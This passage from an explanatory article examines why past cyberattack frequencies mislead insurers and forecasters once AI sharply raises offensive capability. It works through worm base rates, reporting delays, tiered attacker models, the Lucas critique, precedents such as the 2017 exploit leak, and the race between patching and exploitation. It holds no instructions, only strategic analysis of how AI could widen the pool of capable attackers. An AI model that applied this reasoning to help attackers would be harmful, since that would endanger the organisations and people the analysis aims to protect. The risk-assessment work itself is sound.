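# Why historical base rates fail for cyber risk when offensive AI capability jumps

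## What is a base rate, and how is one worked out for cyberattacks?

Cyber risk is the risk of loss from attacks on computer systems or from their failure. Insurers, governments and professional forecasters need to estimate how often cyberattacks will happen, and they usually start by counting how often attacks happened in the past. The same method works well for house fires and car crashes. It works as long as the conditions that produce the events stay roughly the same. In 2026 AI systems became much better at writing code to exploit software flaws, so counts from earlier years may not describe future attacks.

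A base rate is how often a kind of event has happened in the past, per unit of time or per organisation exposed. Suppose that 30 out of 1,000 hospitals suffered a ransomware attack last year, in which criminals locked up their files and demanded payment. The base rate is then 3% per hospital per year. The 1,000 hospitals are the reference class, which is the set of past cases that someone chose as comparable and used to calculate the rate.

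Attack frequency, written λ (the Greek letter lambda) in formulas, is the expected number of attacks of a stated kind per period. It differs from the base rate, which summarizes the record of past attacks, because λ is a property of the process that produced the record and nobody observes it directly. Severity is the loss from one attack. A process is stationary if its underlying rate and spread do not change over time. Anyone who uses a base rate as next year's λ without adjusting it is assuming that the process is stationary.

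Actuaries, who do the mathematics of insurance, build on these quantities. *Cyber Risk Accumulation* (Pain, 2023) describes the standard method, in which they use the number and size of past losses to infer one probability distribution for frequency and another for severity. They then combine the two, often by simulating a year many thousands of times. Each time, they draw a number of events, draw a loss for each event, and add up the losses. The result is a range of possible yearly totals, each with a probability, which insurers need to set prices and hold reserves.

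Forecasters start from a count of past attacks mostly because the alternative is to imagine how an attack might unfold. An analyst who does that can make almost any probability feel right, since each step sounds plausible by itself. A count includes the years when nothing happened, which imagined scenarios tend to leave out, and other people can check and dispute it. Forecasters then adjust the number for whatever is special about the case.

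### Two worms in sixteen years

Very large computer worms make a good worked example because there are so few. A worm is malicious software that spreads from machine to machine without the attacker having to break into each one. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study from the research organisation GovAI, counts two worms since 2009 that wiped, encrypted or corrupted data on large numbers of systems and did at least $1 billion of damage. Both were in 2017. WannaCry, apparently an attempt to raise money for North Korea, infected about 230,000 systems and cost roughly $1 billion. NotPetya, a Russian attack on Ukraine that spread well beyond it, infected about 670,000 and cost roughly $10 billion.

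Getting from two events to a forecast takes a model of how events arrive. The usual first choice is the Poisson model, in which events arrive independently of one another at a constant rate λ. The probability of exactly k events in t years is then

P(k) = (λt)^k × e^(−λt) / k!

and the natural estimate of λ is the number of events divided by the number of years. For the period from 2009 to 2025 that is 2 / 16 = 0.125 a year, which Halstead and Righetti give as a probability of around 13% a year.

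The figure of 0.125 is a rate, not a probability. Setting k = 0 and t = 1 in the formula gives a chance of e^(−0.125), or about 88%, that a year has no such worm, and so about 12% that it has at least one. The rate and the probability are nearly equal for rare events, but the gap grows as the rate rises. At a rate of one event a year, the chance of at least one in a year is 63%, not 100%. At the worm rate, the chance of at least one in five years is 46%.

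Two events are very little data, and the same model can be used to calculate how uncertain the estimate is. If λ were about 0.02 a year, there would be only a 5% chance of two or more worms in 16 years, and if it were about 0.39, there would be a 5% chance of two or fewer. These values are the ends of the 90% interval, and they correspond to one worm of this kind every 45 years and one every two and a half years. The interval around the 13% estimate therefore spans a factor of nearly eighteen, even before considering whether AI has changed the rate.

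Even that probably overstates how much we know, because the interval assumes the Poisson model holds, and these two events were not independent. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published exploits (code that uses a software flaw to gain access or control) that the US National Security Agency had developed. Both worms used them within two months. If the two attacks had been unrelated, the chance of both landing in the same year out of 16 would have been about one in 16. One could reasonably count the leak as a single event instead, which halves the rate to about 6% a year and gives an interval from 0.003 to 0.30. The count also depends on the $1 billion threshold. WannaCry's estimated damage is right at that threshold, so a slightly lower estimate would also leave a count of one.

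The estimate of average yearly losses is even less reliable. The two worms did about $11 billion of damage over 16 years, or $0.7 billion a year, and NotPetya accounts for $10 billion of that total. WannaCry also contained an accidental kill switch, which stopped it after seven hours. Halstead and Righetti think that worst-case versions of either attack could have done damage on the order of $100 billion. If one of them had, the count would still be two and the base rate would still be 13%, but the average yearly loss would be about ten times as high. More generally, Pain points out that history is only one draw from the things that might have happened. Routine events happen often enough for the record to cover most of the realistic possibilities, but rare and severe ones do not.

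### Choosing what to count

Choosing data-damaging worms as the class and starting the count in 2009 are both judgment calls. Other choices are just as easy to defend, and they give very different answers.

Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* uses a much wider class, which includes any cyber event that hit a significant number of victims and cost at least $800 million. Its totals imply about 25 such events between 1998 and 2024. At least one of them, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, was a system error and not an attack. For their background on worms, Halstead and Righetti use an earlier Johansmeyer list of 21 attacks, which runs to 2023. Seventeen of the attacks were worms, and only four of those worms damaged data. Halstead and Righetti attribute eight of the worms to individual hackers, but put a question mark next to five of those attributions.

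| Reference class | Events | Years | Rate per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-damaging worms over $1 billion, 2009–2025 | 2 | 16 | 0.13 | 0.02–0.39 |
| Data-damaging worms, 1998–2023 | 4 | 26 | 0.15 | 0.05–0.35 |
| All major worms, 1998–2023 | 17 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.42–0.98 |
| Major worms by individuals, 1998–2004 | 8 | 7 | 1.14 | 0.57–2.06 |
| Major worms by individuals, 2005–2023 | 0 | 19 | 0 | 0–0.16 |
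| All cyber catastrophes over $800 million, 1998–2024 | about 25 | 27 | 0.93 | 0.64–1.29 |

The rates range from zero to more than one a year, and several of the intervals do not overlap. More data of the same kind would not settle the disagreement, because it is about which past cases resemble the future.

The two rows for individuals differ because lone hackers regularly released worms that infected hundreds of thousands or millions of machines before 2005, and then stopped. Halstead and Righetti attribute this to better defences. Most of the early worms spread by email, and by 2004 Microsoft's new filters were catching more than 90% of spam. Microsoft also began regular security updates in 2003, and a change to default settings in 2004 raised the share of up-to-date Windows XP users from 5% to 90%. A forecaster at the end of 2004 who trusted the base rate would have expected about twenty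 more such worms by 2023, but there were none. So the process was not stationary even then, although in that case the base rate overstated the risk. Which row to use today depends on whether one expects AI to restore the ability individuals lost.

Damage thresholds also cause problems because loss estimates are unreliable. The early list puts the damage from two email worms, SoBig and MyDoom, at $65 billion and $67 billion. Halstead and Righetti consider both figures substantial overestimates and report that Johansmeyer is sceptical of them too. They still believe worms declined after 2005, because independent evidence shows how many machines the early ones infected. Recent loss estimates are not much more reliable. For the 2023 attack on users of the file-transfer program MOVEit, one public estimate exceeds $9 billion, while Johansmeyer, after talking to insurance executives, prefers $1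 billion.

Johansmeyer also notes that four catastrophes fell within 16 months from May 2023, a rate of three a year. The increase may be real, but counting from the first event of a cluster always gives a high rate, and the four events were small by the standards of the list.

### What incident data count and miss

Everyday cyberattacks are harder to count than conspicuous ones, such as a worm that wipes the computers of hospitals and shipping companies. The first difficulty is that people count different things. An attempt may be just a fraudulent email that someone deletes. An incident is an attack that somebody noticed and recorded. A breach means that someone got into data or systems without permission, and a claim means that a policyholder has asked an insurer to pay. Security researchers can log huge numbers of attempts with honeypots, which are decoy systems set up only to attract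 attackers. According to Weber, Scherer and colleagues (2024) in *Cyber Insurance*, matching those attempts to the very few that cause a loss is still an unsolved research problem.

The base rate for cyberattacks depends heavily on what counts as an attack. In DSIT and Home Office's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a British government study with fieldwork from August to December 2025, 43% of businesses reported some kind of breach or attack in the previous 12 months, but only 19% had been the victim of a cyber crime in the legal sense. Without phishing, in which attackers send fraudulent messages to trick staff, that figure falls to 3%, and 1% reported ransomware. All four are valid base rates for "cyberattacks on British businesses", although the highest is more than forty times the lowest.

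The survey covers only attacks that organisations identified and were willing to mention. Official records and press reports include fewer. DSIT and Home Office found that 40% of businesses that had identified a breach or attack had reported their most disruptive one to anyone outside the organisation. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) cites the loss of reputation and trust as a reason firms keep quiet, and concludes that a great many events are missing from Advisen, a commercial database that much of the research relies on. Sangari (2022), in *Correcting for Reporting Delays in Cyber Incidents*, notes that often only public companies and holders of personal data have a duty to report, so smaller events may never be disclosed.

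Under-reporting distorts a trend mainly when the share of attacks that goes unreported changes, as it often does. New laws require more firms to report, journalists pay more attention, and the companies that maintain databases add new sources. Any of these can raise the count while the number of attacks stays flat.

### Late reports

Delays in discovery and reporting, by contrast, make the count too low. Some victims take years to discover a breach, and Sangari cites cases in which reporting took five to ten years. The most recent part of any record is therefore the least complete, which makes attacks appear to be declining.

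Eling, Ibragimov and Ning tried to correct for this in *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (2022). They studied three datasets: Advisen, with 111,253 incidents after cleaning; SAS OpRisk, which covers only losses above $100,000; and the data breaches listed by the non-profit Privacy Rights Clearinghouse. They did not merge the datasets, partly because the events have no common identifier and partly to see whether the same pattern appeared in each.

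Advisen records when an event happened, when someone first gave notice of it, and when it entered the database. The first notice came an average of 182 days after the event (median 33), and the database entry came an average of 836 days after that (median 538). When Eling and colleagues reconstructed the database as it stood in 2009, 2013, 2017 and 2021, each snapshot showed a decline in its latest years, which they attribute to events that had not yet been entered.

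In outline, the correction uses older months, whose reports have nearly all come in, to estimate what share of events usually reaches the database after a given delay. If 40% normally arrive within two years, and the database holds 400 events for a month two years ago, the best guess for that month is 1,000. Eling and colleagues did this once for each of the two delays. They used a negative binomial model for the monthly counts, which lets counts scatter more widely than a Poisson model does. After the correction, the apparent levelling-off in the Advisen data became a steady rise up to 2021, much faster than in the raw numbers. The SAS data, used as a check, also showed a slight rise in cyber events, while operational losses in general were falling. Sangari likewise found that correcting for delay turned a recent decline into an increase.

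Avanzi, Tan and colleagues (2023) raise a serious objection to this result in *On the evolution of data breach reporting patterns and frequency*. They argue that nobody outside Advisen knows its collection standards, so a rising count may partly reflect more diligent collecting. They also complain that the correction for reporting delays is too opaque for readers to tell how it handles changes in those delays. Delays have been getting longer. According to UNSW BusinessThink's *Data breach reporting crisis*, an article about the research, California received 65% of the reports for breaches from early 2012 within two quarters, but took three quarters to reach that share for breaches from late 2021. A correction that relied on the old pattern would count too few recent events.

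Avanzi and colleagues instead used the notices that firms must by law send to the attorneys general of eight US states, where the reporting rules have been more consistent. After applying their own correction for late reports, they found that the frequency of breaches in all eight states was fairly stable until 2020 and then rose. Their data are probably better evidence on timing, but they cover only data breaches, which excludes, for instance, an attack that halts a factory without exposing personal records. Both teams find frequency rising at the end of their data, but they disagree about the decade before.

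In 2022, Eling, Ibragimov and Ning found six change points in the total number of events, dates at which the trend bent, and described them as changing regimes. In the revised *Time dynamics of cyber risk* (2023), they examined malicious events separately and found exponential growth over two decades with no significant break. Even with smooth growth, a historical average can be a poor forecast. If attacks grew by 25% every year, to take an invented figure, the average of the past ten years would be little more than a third of next year's number.

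Severity is hard to estimate because most losses are unknown and a few of the known ones are enormous. Of the 53,317 malicious incidents in Advisen, Eling and colleagues had a known financial loss for 2,476, fewer than one in twenty. The median loss was $150,000 and the mean was $17.8 million, so a small number of incidents make up most of the total. Statisticians call such a distribution heavy-tailed: the chance of a loss greater than x shrinks only in proportion to x^(−ζ), where a smaller ζ (zeta) means a heavier tail. When ζ is 1 or less, the distribution has no finite mean. The average of past losses then never stabilizes, however long the record, because a new loss eventually occurs that is far larger than all the earlier ones. Eling and colleagues found infinite means in most of their estimates.

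### Doubts that predate the 2026 models

People who work with these data were uneasy about stationarity, the assumption that the underlying risk stays the same over time, well before the AI models of 2026. Pain wrote in 2023 that the past might not be a reliable guide even with richer loss data, because a small shift in the balance between hackers and defenders could substantially change both the likelihood and the cost of an incident. In a February 2024 report for ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, Weber and colleagues called the data non-stationary. Unlike natural disasters, they wrote, cyber risk involves attackers and defenders who keep learning from each other, and new technology brings risks that no historical record contains. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Cyber Data* (updated April 2026) makes much the same point without using the term: actuaries often treat past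 events as indicative of future risk, but an attacker who finds one hole patched will look for another.

Possible fixes listed by Weber and colleagues include adding a trend, letting the model's parameters vary over time, and combining the statistics with expert opinion. They lean towards using expert opinion because finding a break in a series from the data alone requires a long series, and cyber loss records are short.

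## Why does a jump in attackers' capability make past frequencies misleading?

A count of past attacks depends on who was able to attack at the time. If AI lets many more people carry out a kind of attack that used to take rare skill, the record describes a smaller and different group from the one that will produce next year's attacks. Splitting attack frequency by level of skill shows how large the resulting error can be:

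λ = Σ Nᵢ × cᵢ × aᵢ

The sum runs over tiers of skill. In each tier i, N is the number of actors (people, gangs or states), c is the share of them able to carry out the attack, and a is the number of attacks each able actor launches per year. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) breaks down the expected cost of AI-assisted attacks similarly, as number of actors × attempts per actor per year × chance of success × damage.

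In an invented example, attackers fall into two tiers. The top tier has 10 actors, such as the cyber units of major states. Nearly all of them could carry out a given attack, but they rarely want to. The middle tier has 5,000 skilled individuals, each with only a one in 10,000 chance of being able to do it. Then AI raises that chance to one in 100 and changes nothing else.

| Tier | Actors | Share able | Attacks per able actor per year | Attacks per year |
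|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top, before and after | 10 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Middle, before | 5,000 | 0.0001 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Middle, after | 5,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

The total rises from 0.10 attacks a year (one a decade) to 1.09 (about one every eleven months). The middle tier's share of attacks rises from 10% to 92%.

The old record would probably contain no attacks by the middle tier. At 0.01 attacks a year, there is an 85% chance of seeing none from that tier in 16 years. A longer record would not help much, because it would still show only what people did who were already able to attack. If mid-tier actors were a hundred times less inclined to attack, at 0.0002 attacks per able actor per year, the old total would have been 0.09 instead of 0.10, a difference that no realistic record could detect. But after the same jump in ability, the total would be 0.10 instead of 1.09. So two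 nearly identical records can be followed by attack rates that differ by a factor of ten, depending on how many people would attack if they could.

### Who is able and who is willing

Halstead and Righetti made estimates of this kind for data-damaging worms. They argue that the hardest step is developing an "elite exploit", which works on more than 10 million systems, needs no action by the victim, and lets the attacker run code remotely with administrator privileges or higher. The table gives their median estimates. The numbers of actors come from a small survey and are rough.

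| Tier | Number of actors | Can develop an elite exploit | Can do the other steps | At least one would attack in a year if able |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist hackers | about 1 million | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 | 0.1% | 8% | 85% |
| Criminal gangs and similar groups | 100–1,000 | 6% | 33% | 4% |
| States such as North Korea and Iran | 10–50 | 33% | 100% | 4% |
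| The most capable states | about 5 | 95% | 100% | 3% |

Attackers lower in the table are more able to build a destructive worm but less willing to release one. The people who cannot build one are the group most likely to include someone who would release it, partly because there are so many of them. If that is right, the low base rate for such worms reflects a shortage of skill much more than a shortage of motive.

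Willingness is also the hardest value to estimate. For criminal gangs and similar groups, Halstead and Righetti's figure is 4%, while the median was 60% among the cybersecurity experts they surveyed and 90% among expert forecasters. Only four experts answered that part of the survey, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. Still, we would expect estimates to differ this widely when there are hardly any relevant past cases.

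Their model multiplies ability by willingness to get a yearly attack probability pᵢ for each tier, then calculates the chance that at least one tier attacks as 1 − Π(1 − pᵢ). With the table's figures, the result is about 4% a year, which is inside the wide interval around the 13% base rate. If AI raised individual professionals' chance of developing an elite exploit from 0.1% to 25% and nothing else changed, the total would rise only to about 6%, because these hackers would still have just an 8% chance of managing the other steps. If AI also did those steps for them, the total would be about 25%. The size of the increase therefore depends heavily on whether AI helps with the other steps too. Halstead and Righetti think that an AI able to write elite exploits would probably also be good at the rest of the work, since both draw on general coding ability.

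The model has no separate term for the number of actors in a tier, so it cannot represent several attacks in a year from a tier with many actors. Halstead and Righetti say that in retrospect it might have been better to include such a term.

Murray and colleagues modelled nine attack scenarios, from amateur crime to state operations, and found no uniform pattern of AI helping less skilled attackers most. None of their four factors accounted for most of the increase in risk. Their evidence is thin, since human experts estimated AI's effect for only one scenario and language models playing the part of experts estimated it for the rest. But the two-tier example describes attacks that require a lot of skill and that many people without that skill would be willing to carry out. It does not fit phishing, which almost anyone could already do.

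### How smooth progress can produce a sudden rise

The rise in attacks can be sudden even if AI improves smoothly. If the share of mid-tier actors who are able in the invented example starts at one in 10,000 and doubles every year, the total attack frequency in successive years is 0.10, 0.11, 0.13, 0.17, 0.25, 0.41, 0.73 and 1.37. The growth in mid-tier attacks is hard to see in the first few years because the top tier's steady 0.09 makes up most of the total.

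Extrapolating the trend instead of using the plain average would still underestimate the frequency. Over the first four years the frequency grows by about 19% a year, and four more years at that pace would bring it to 0.35, about a quarter of the true figure. In practice, a forecaster would not even know this growth rate, because they would see only attacks and not the underlying frequency. The expected number of attacks in the first four years is about 0.5, so there is a 60% chance of no attacks at all, which would leave no trend to extrapolate.

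Extrapolating from the steep part of the curve leads to the opposite error, an overestimate. Growth must eventually slow, because the share of capable actors cannot exceed 100% and defenders adapt.

A little extra help can also greatly increase the share of people able to carry out a hard attack. If skill follows a bell curve, the top one in 10,000 people are at least 3.7 standard deviations above average, and the top one in 100 are at least 2.3 above. If only one in 10,000 people could carry out an attack before, help worth 1.4 standard deviations would therefore multiply the number who can by a hundred. The same help would make little difference to an easy attack, which most of the tier could already carry out.

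The effect is sharper when an attack has several steps, because failure at any one of them stops the attack. An AI that improves at everything except the hardest step may therefore leave the attack out of reach for most people. Once it can do that step too, the earlier improvements start to matter. This order of events is at least plausible for worms, since frontier models were good at finding software flaws before they were good at exploiting them. Attacks could therefore jump even if AI capability grew steadily.

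### A precise average of the wrong thing

For common attacks, there is plenty of data, but most of it predates the jump. Suppose a country records 100 incidents a month for 60 months, and the rate then doubles to 200 for three months. The average over all 63 months is 6,600 / 63, or 104.8 incidents a month. Under a Poisson model, the standard error of that average is √(104.8 / 63), or about 1.3, which gives a 95% interval of about 102 to 107, well below the true current rate of 200.

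The interval is narrow because it reflects only chance variation around a constant rate, not the possibility that the rate changed. A longer history makes the problem worse. If the history had 120 months at 100 rather than 60 months, the average would fall to 102.4 and the interval would shrink to about 101 to 104. Even with the original 60 months, the average would not reach 150 until the new rate had lasted 60 months. The three recent months alone give a much wider interval, about 184 to 216, but it contains the new rate.

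The change is obvious in these figures, since a Poisson process with a mean of 105 practically never produces a month of 200. It is harder to detect in real data, because monthly counts vary more than the Poisson model allows and late reporting hides recent increases. If only half of the latest incidents have reached the database, 200 a month looks like 100. In the Advisen database, entries typically appeared more than a year after the event, so a doubling could go unseen for most of the term of a one-year insurance policy. Statistical methods that give recent data more weight can help, but they have to distinguish a real change from an unlucky quarter.

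CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, explains in *What Data Drift Means for Cyber Insurance Models* that an insurer sets a policy's price from a snapshot of the world at the start, and the world has changed by the time the policy ends. The model is in effect "pricing one system while insuring another".

### Attackers respond to profit and defences

So far we have treated the number of attacks per able actor, a, as a constant, but it results from attackers' decisions. Unlike hurricanes, criminals choose their targets, and they look for the companies with the weakest security and the most money.

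Attackers also weigh the risk of punishment, and Halstead and Righetti give several examples. The criminal group behind Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected about 10 million machines, never used it for a major attack because it had attracted too much attention. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of the DarkSide gang after the attack on the US fuel company Colonial Pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. Another gang, BlackMatter, left certain sectors alone to avoid similar trouble.

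North Korea's record suggests that the frequency of worms also depends partly on what else skilled attackers could do for profit. The bitcoin addresses linked to WannaCry received only about $250,000, while North Korean hackers took $81 million from Bangladesh's central bank and up to $1.5 billion from a cryptocurrency exchange. North Korea has not released a worm on WannaCry's scale since. Lack of capability may be part of the reason, but targeted theft clearly pays better.

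Economists know this difficulty as the Lucas critique. Robert Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), was writing about models that governments used to choose economic policy. Past data showed that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high, and the models implied that a government could keep unemployment down for good by accepting more inflation. In general form, such a model is

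yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, θ, εₜ)

where y is the state of the economy, x is policy and other outside influences, ε is random shocks, and θ is a set of parameters that economists estimate from past data. To test a new policy, they changed x and kept θ the same. Lucas objected that θ is not a constant of nature. It comes from the decisions of workers and firms, who choose what is best for them given what they expect. A new policy changes what they expect, so it changes their decisions and therefore θ. The better estimates of θ that come from more data do not solve this, because they are estimates of how people behaved under the old policy.

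In cyber risk, attack frequency plays the role of θ, and x includes the quality of defences, the price of hacking tools and the chance of arrest. The old data doesn't include how attackers and firms will react to a jump in AI capability. If AI makes attacks cheaper, existing attackers will attack more and new ones will start. If most firms respond by keeping good backups, ransomware becomes less profitable and criminals will look for another way to get paid.

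Lucas thought these models made good short-term forecasts, because forecasters kept adjusting them for recent errors and because people usually adapt slowly. He expected "large, unpredictable errors" in long-term forecasts and in comparisons of economic policies. By analogy, a regularly updated base rate may predict next month's ransomware claims well but predict claims in the last months of a one-year insurance policy badly.

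Lucas also treated technological change as a separate source of drift, which a random walk probably describes well. In a random walk, each period adds an independent random step to the last value. This suits ordinary progress, where next year's step will probably be about as large as past ones. A capability jump is a far larger step than the record would suggest, and attackers and defenders then react to it.

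Terrorism researchers had a similar argument about whether to treat attackers as random. Probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates risk by multiplying probabilities along a tree of possible events, grew out of the study of engineering failures and random hazards. In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security applied it to bioterrorism. The National Academies reviewed the result in 2008 and found that it treated terrorists' decisions as random events, with probabilities that did not depend on the consequences of the attack. If a city stockpiled a treatment for one disease, an attack with that disease would do less harm, and a real terrorist might switch to another. In a model of this kind, the original attack would remain just as likely as before. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), by Parnell, Borio and colleagues who served on the review committee,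 lists the failure to consider terrorists as intelligent adversaries among the main shortcomings.

*Towards a Reconceptualisation of Cyber Risk* (2018) applies this argument to computer security. It found that practitioners talk about risk mainly in terms of an adversary who exploits a weakness, and say little about probability and consequence. It concludes that cyber risk has little meaning outside decisions made under threat from an opponent. This probably goes too far, because an insurer with thousands of customers does not need to predict which one each gang will attack next. If attackers move from one customer to another, the total number of claims may hardly change. The argument is strongest when many attackers adapt in the same direction at once, as they might after a capability jump.

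A more radical proposal is to give up probability for deliberate attacks. *Towards a Theory of Quantitative Vulnerability Analysis for Engineering Systems* (2026) replaces it with possibility, dividing the likelihood of each state by that of the likeliest one:

π(s) = L(s) / max L(t)

The likeliest state always has a possibility of 1, and several states can share that value. Unlike probabilities, possibilities do not have to add up to 1, so raising one need not lower another. An engineer can therefore treat several attacks as fully possible without claiming to know which one the attacker will choose. This is useful for designing a power station or a network, but much less useful for setting a premium, because a possibility of 1 does not indicate how many attacks to expect in a year.

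### Three earlier breaks

There are at least three cases in which the ability to attack changed quickly enough to test this reasoning. None of them involved AI.

In the earliest case, attackers' ability fell. Individual hackers stopped releasing large worms around 2005, and the few that followed came from criminal groups and later from states. Halstead and Righetti cite estimates by Calleja and colleagues that ILOVEYOU, which infected about 50 million machines in 2000, took about two person-weeks to write, and that MyDoom took about eight person-months in 2004. Halstead and Righetti themselves estimate that WannaCry took state hackers between three person-months and two person-years, assuming the exploit was already available.

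In terms of the formula, better defences cut the share of individuals capable of such attacks to almost nothing. Halstead and Righetti assume that people are still willing to carry them out, so they expect AI to bring them back. That may be only half right, because a talented hacker in 2000 had few ways to make money from a worm, and about an eighth of the major worms seem to have been attempts to show off. Today the same person could make a living from ransomware. If AI restores the lost ability, some of it will probably be used for profitable crimes instead.

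The 2017 leak of exploits from the US National Security Agency (NSA) is a clear example of a bottleneck disappearing. NSA analysts reportedly spent nearly a year finding the flaw behind an exploit called EternalBlue and writing the code, and the agency then used it secretly for at least five years. At the end of 2016, a forecaster who counted data-damaging worms over the previous eight years would have found none. The ability to make one existed throughout that time, but it did not affect the count because the agency used it for spying.

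The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April 2017. WannaCry followed on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June, 74 days after the leak. An early version of WannaCry that security researchers found in February could not spread from machine to machine, and the leaked exploit added that ability. A third worm, EternalRocks, used seven of the leaked tools in May but carried nothing destructive, and its developer soon shut it down.

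Two features of this episode limit what one can conclude from it. First, both destructive worms came from states. Many hobbyists and criminals had access to the same published code, and Halstead and Righetti think some of them would have been willing to use it, yet none produced anything comparable before most systems had the patch. The other steps were evidently still too hard for them. Second, Russia and North Korea may already have had such exploits before the leak and been reluctant to waste them on a worm, since an exploit loses most of its value once it is publicly known. In that case, the leak made these states more willing to attack but no more able, because it gave them exploits that would soon be worthless anyway.

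The effect of the leak was also temporary, as there has been no worm of this kind since 2017. The leak released a fixed stock of exploits, and patches gradually made them useless. An AI system that can keep finding new exploits would be a continuing source of them, so in this respect the danger may be greater than it was in 2017.

In 2019 the change affected everyday crime, as ransomware-as-a-service became widespread. Developers rent out finished ransomware to other criminals for a share of the ransoms, so those criminals no longer need to write any software. According to CyberCube's *Cyber Insurance in the Age of Claude Mythos* (2026), written after the AI company Anthropic announced a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws, the spread of these services and a serious Windows flaw called BlueKeep led to a spike in insurance claims. Loss ratios, which are claims as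 a percentage of premiums, rose by an average of 30 percentage points across the US industry. A rise from a hypothetical 40% to 70% would mean three-quarters more claims per dollar of premium. Insurers grasped the full extent of the increase only in early 2020, when they published their 2019 results.

This case rests on many more events than the 2017 one, but its cause is less certain. A loss ratio combines the number of claims, their size and the price of cover, so it doesn't show how much frequency rose. The explanation also comes from a company that sells risk models. The case is still probably the best precedent for what insurers fear from AI, because it shows that better tools for ordinary criminals can make an industry unprofitable within a year, even if the most sophisticated attacks don't advance. CyberCube's current model estimates a low single-digit percentage chance of another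 30-point rise in the loss ratio.

### Defenders gain too

Capabilities that help an attacker find a flaw also help the software's maker find and fix it. A capability jump might therefore make attacks less frequent, and past frequencies would then overestimate future ones, as they did for email worms after 2004. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) considers it an open question whether the recent step change in AI models will help or harm cyber resilience overall.

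Halstead and Righetti try to work out the answer step by step:

| Step | Who gains from AI |
|---|---|
| Finding flaws | Unclear, since both sides can do it |
| Writing exploits | Attackers |
| Writing patches | Defenders |
| Installing patches | Attackers, for up to about three months |
| Fixing flaws before release | Defenders, in the longer term |
| Learning from major attacks | Defenders, in the longer term |

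At the first step, much depends on whether attackers and defenders find the same flaws. If they do, each flaw a defender fixes is one an attacker can no longer use. Automation might make this overlap more likely because both sides would be using similar tools, but it might not, since people use different models and instruct them differently.

The argument for a dangerous period depends on how quickly organizations install patches. AI can speed up finding flaws and writing exploits and patches, but it has less effect on how soon a hospital or a small firm installs an update. Somebody may have to test the update first, or take a machine out of service. Attackers can also study a published patch to learn what it fixes, then target anyone who has not installed it.

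Suppose defenders patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every ten days. If attackers need 30 days to write an exploit, 12.5% of the machines are still vulnerable when it is ready. If AI cuts the work to one day, 93% are still vulnerable. The number of exposed machines is more than seven times as high, even though there are no more attackers and defenders patch just as fast.

Halstead and Righetti therefore expect more risk from worms for two weeks to three months after a more capable model is released, unless governments or companies speed up patching. Their patching figures are uncertain. Data from 2008 to 2014 suggest that half of users had installed a patch after around 100 days. Halstead and Righetti think it plausible that 90% now do so within two weeks to three months for widely used software. After attacks on Microsoft's Exchange email servers in 2021, 80% of servers had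 the patch within ten days and more than 92% within 23 days, although owners had an unusually strong reason to hurry.

After that, they think the direction is unclear. Software makers can use AI to remove flaws from a product before release, when attackers don't yet have access to it. Since Apple, Google and Microsoft issue major updates about once a year, the benefit might begin to appear 6 to 12 months after the AI tools do. Its size depends on how many flaws AI keeps finding in software already in use, how much new software people write, and how thoroughly makers check it. If better models keep arriving, they could also start a new dangerous period before the last one ends, and the long-term benefit might always be some months away.

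The balance also differs between pairs of opponents. Halstead and Righetti note that Chinese espionage against the US government is a different contest from ransomware against hospitals. Large companies that install patches within days may become safer while small firms with old equipment become less safe. A single base rate for all businesses could then stay roughly level and be wrong for both groups.

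### Why cyberattacks have not caused a catastrophe

People have long predicted cyber catastrophes, and so far they have been wrong. *The Digital Security Equilibrium*, an essay from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, attributes this to three conditions that have limited the harm. Anyone who expects AI to change this has to say which of those conditions it would remove.

One condition is that societies do not entrust human safety entirely to computers. When Britain's air traffic control system failed in August 2023, airlines cancelled large numbers of flights, but aircraft already in the air landed safely using backup communications and manual flying. Railways are similarly designed so that trains stop if the signals fail. Healthcare is the main exception. A 2023 University of Minnesota study estimated that ransomware led to the deaths of 42 to 67 US Medicare patients from 2016 to 2021.

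This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of mass casualties, however skilled the attackers are. Even an AI that writes perfect exploits cannot stop a pilot from landing by hand. Manual control limits how much harm one attack can do to people, but it does not affect the number of attacks. It also gives little protection against economic loss, as the $10 billion cost of NotPetya showed.

Another condition is that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. According to the essay, defenders have often lost, but attackers have never had a general superiority and probably won't gain one as long as security companies and government agencies keep up with the technology.

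The remaining condition is that only a few highly capable actors have had the most destructive tools, and those actors consider the consequences before using them. China, for example, is thought to be able to attack US critical infrastructure but unlikely to do so outside a serious confrontation, most likely over Taiwan. This matches the top tier in the invented example, where nearly everyone is able to attack but attacks are rare. The essay calls the spread of these tools to new actors the most worrying part of the equilibrium, because AI makes attacks cheaper and easier. Terrorist groups have long wanted powerful cyber weapons but have never got them, and they would have much less reason than a state to hold back.

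## Did offensive AI capability jump, or only grow fast?

A capability jump is a rise in what AI enables attackers to do that is well above the earlier trend. Growth that was already fast and stays equally fast is not a jump. One way to test for a jump is to ask how many months early a new result arrived. If capability doubles every D months, the trend predicts a value of T for today, and a new model reaches H, then

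months ahead = D × log₂(H / T)

Suppose the trend predicts that today's best model can complete a one-hour task, but a new model completes a four-hour task. Four hours is two doublings above one hour, so with a doubling time of 8 months, the new model is 16 months ahead of the trend. How large a lead counts as a jump is a matter of judgement, though a month or two could easily be noise and a year could not.

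In an acceleration, the doubling time gets shorter. The table shows the length, in hours, of the tasks the best model could complete in each of three hypothetical futures.

| Months from now | Steady: doubles every 8 months | Acceleration: doubles every 4.7 months | Jump: fourfold at once, then doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6.7 |
| 12 | 2.8 | 5.9 | 11 |
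| 24 | 8 | 34 | 32 |
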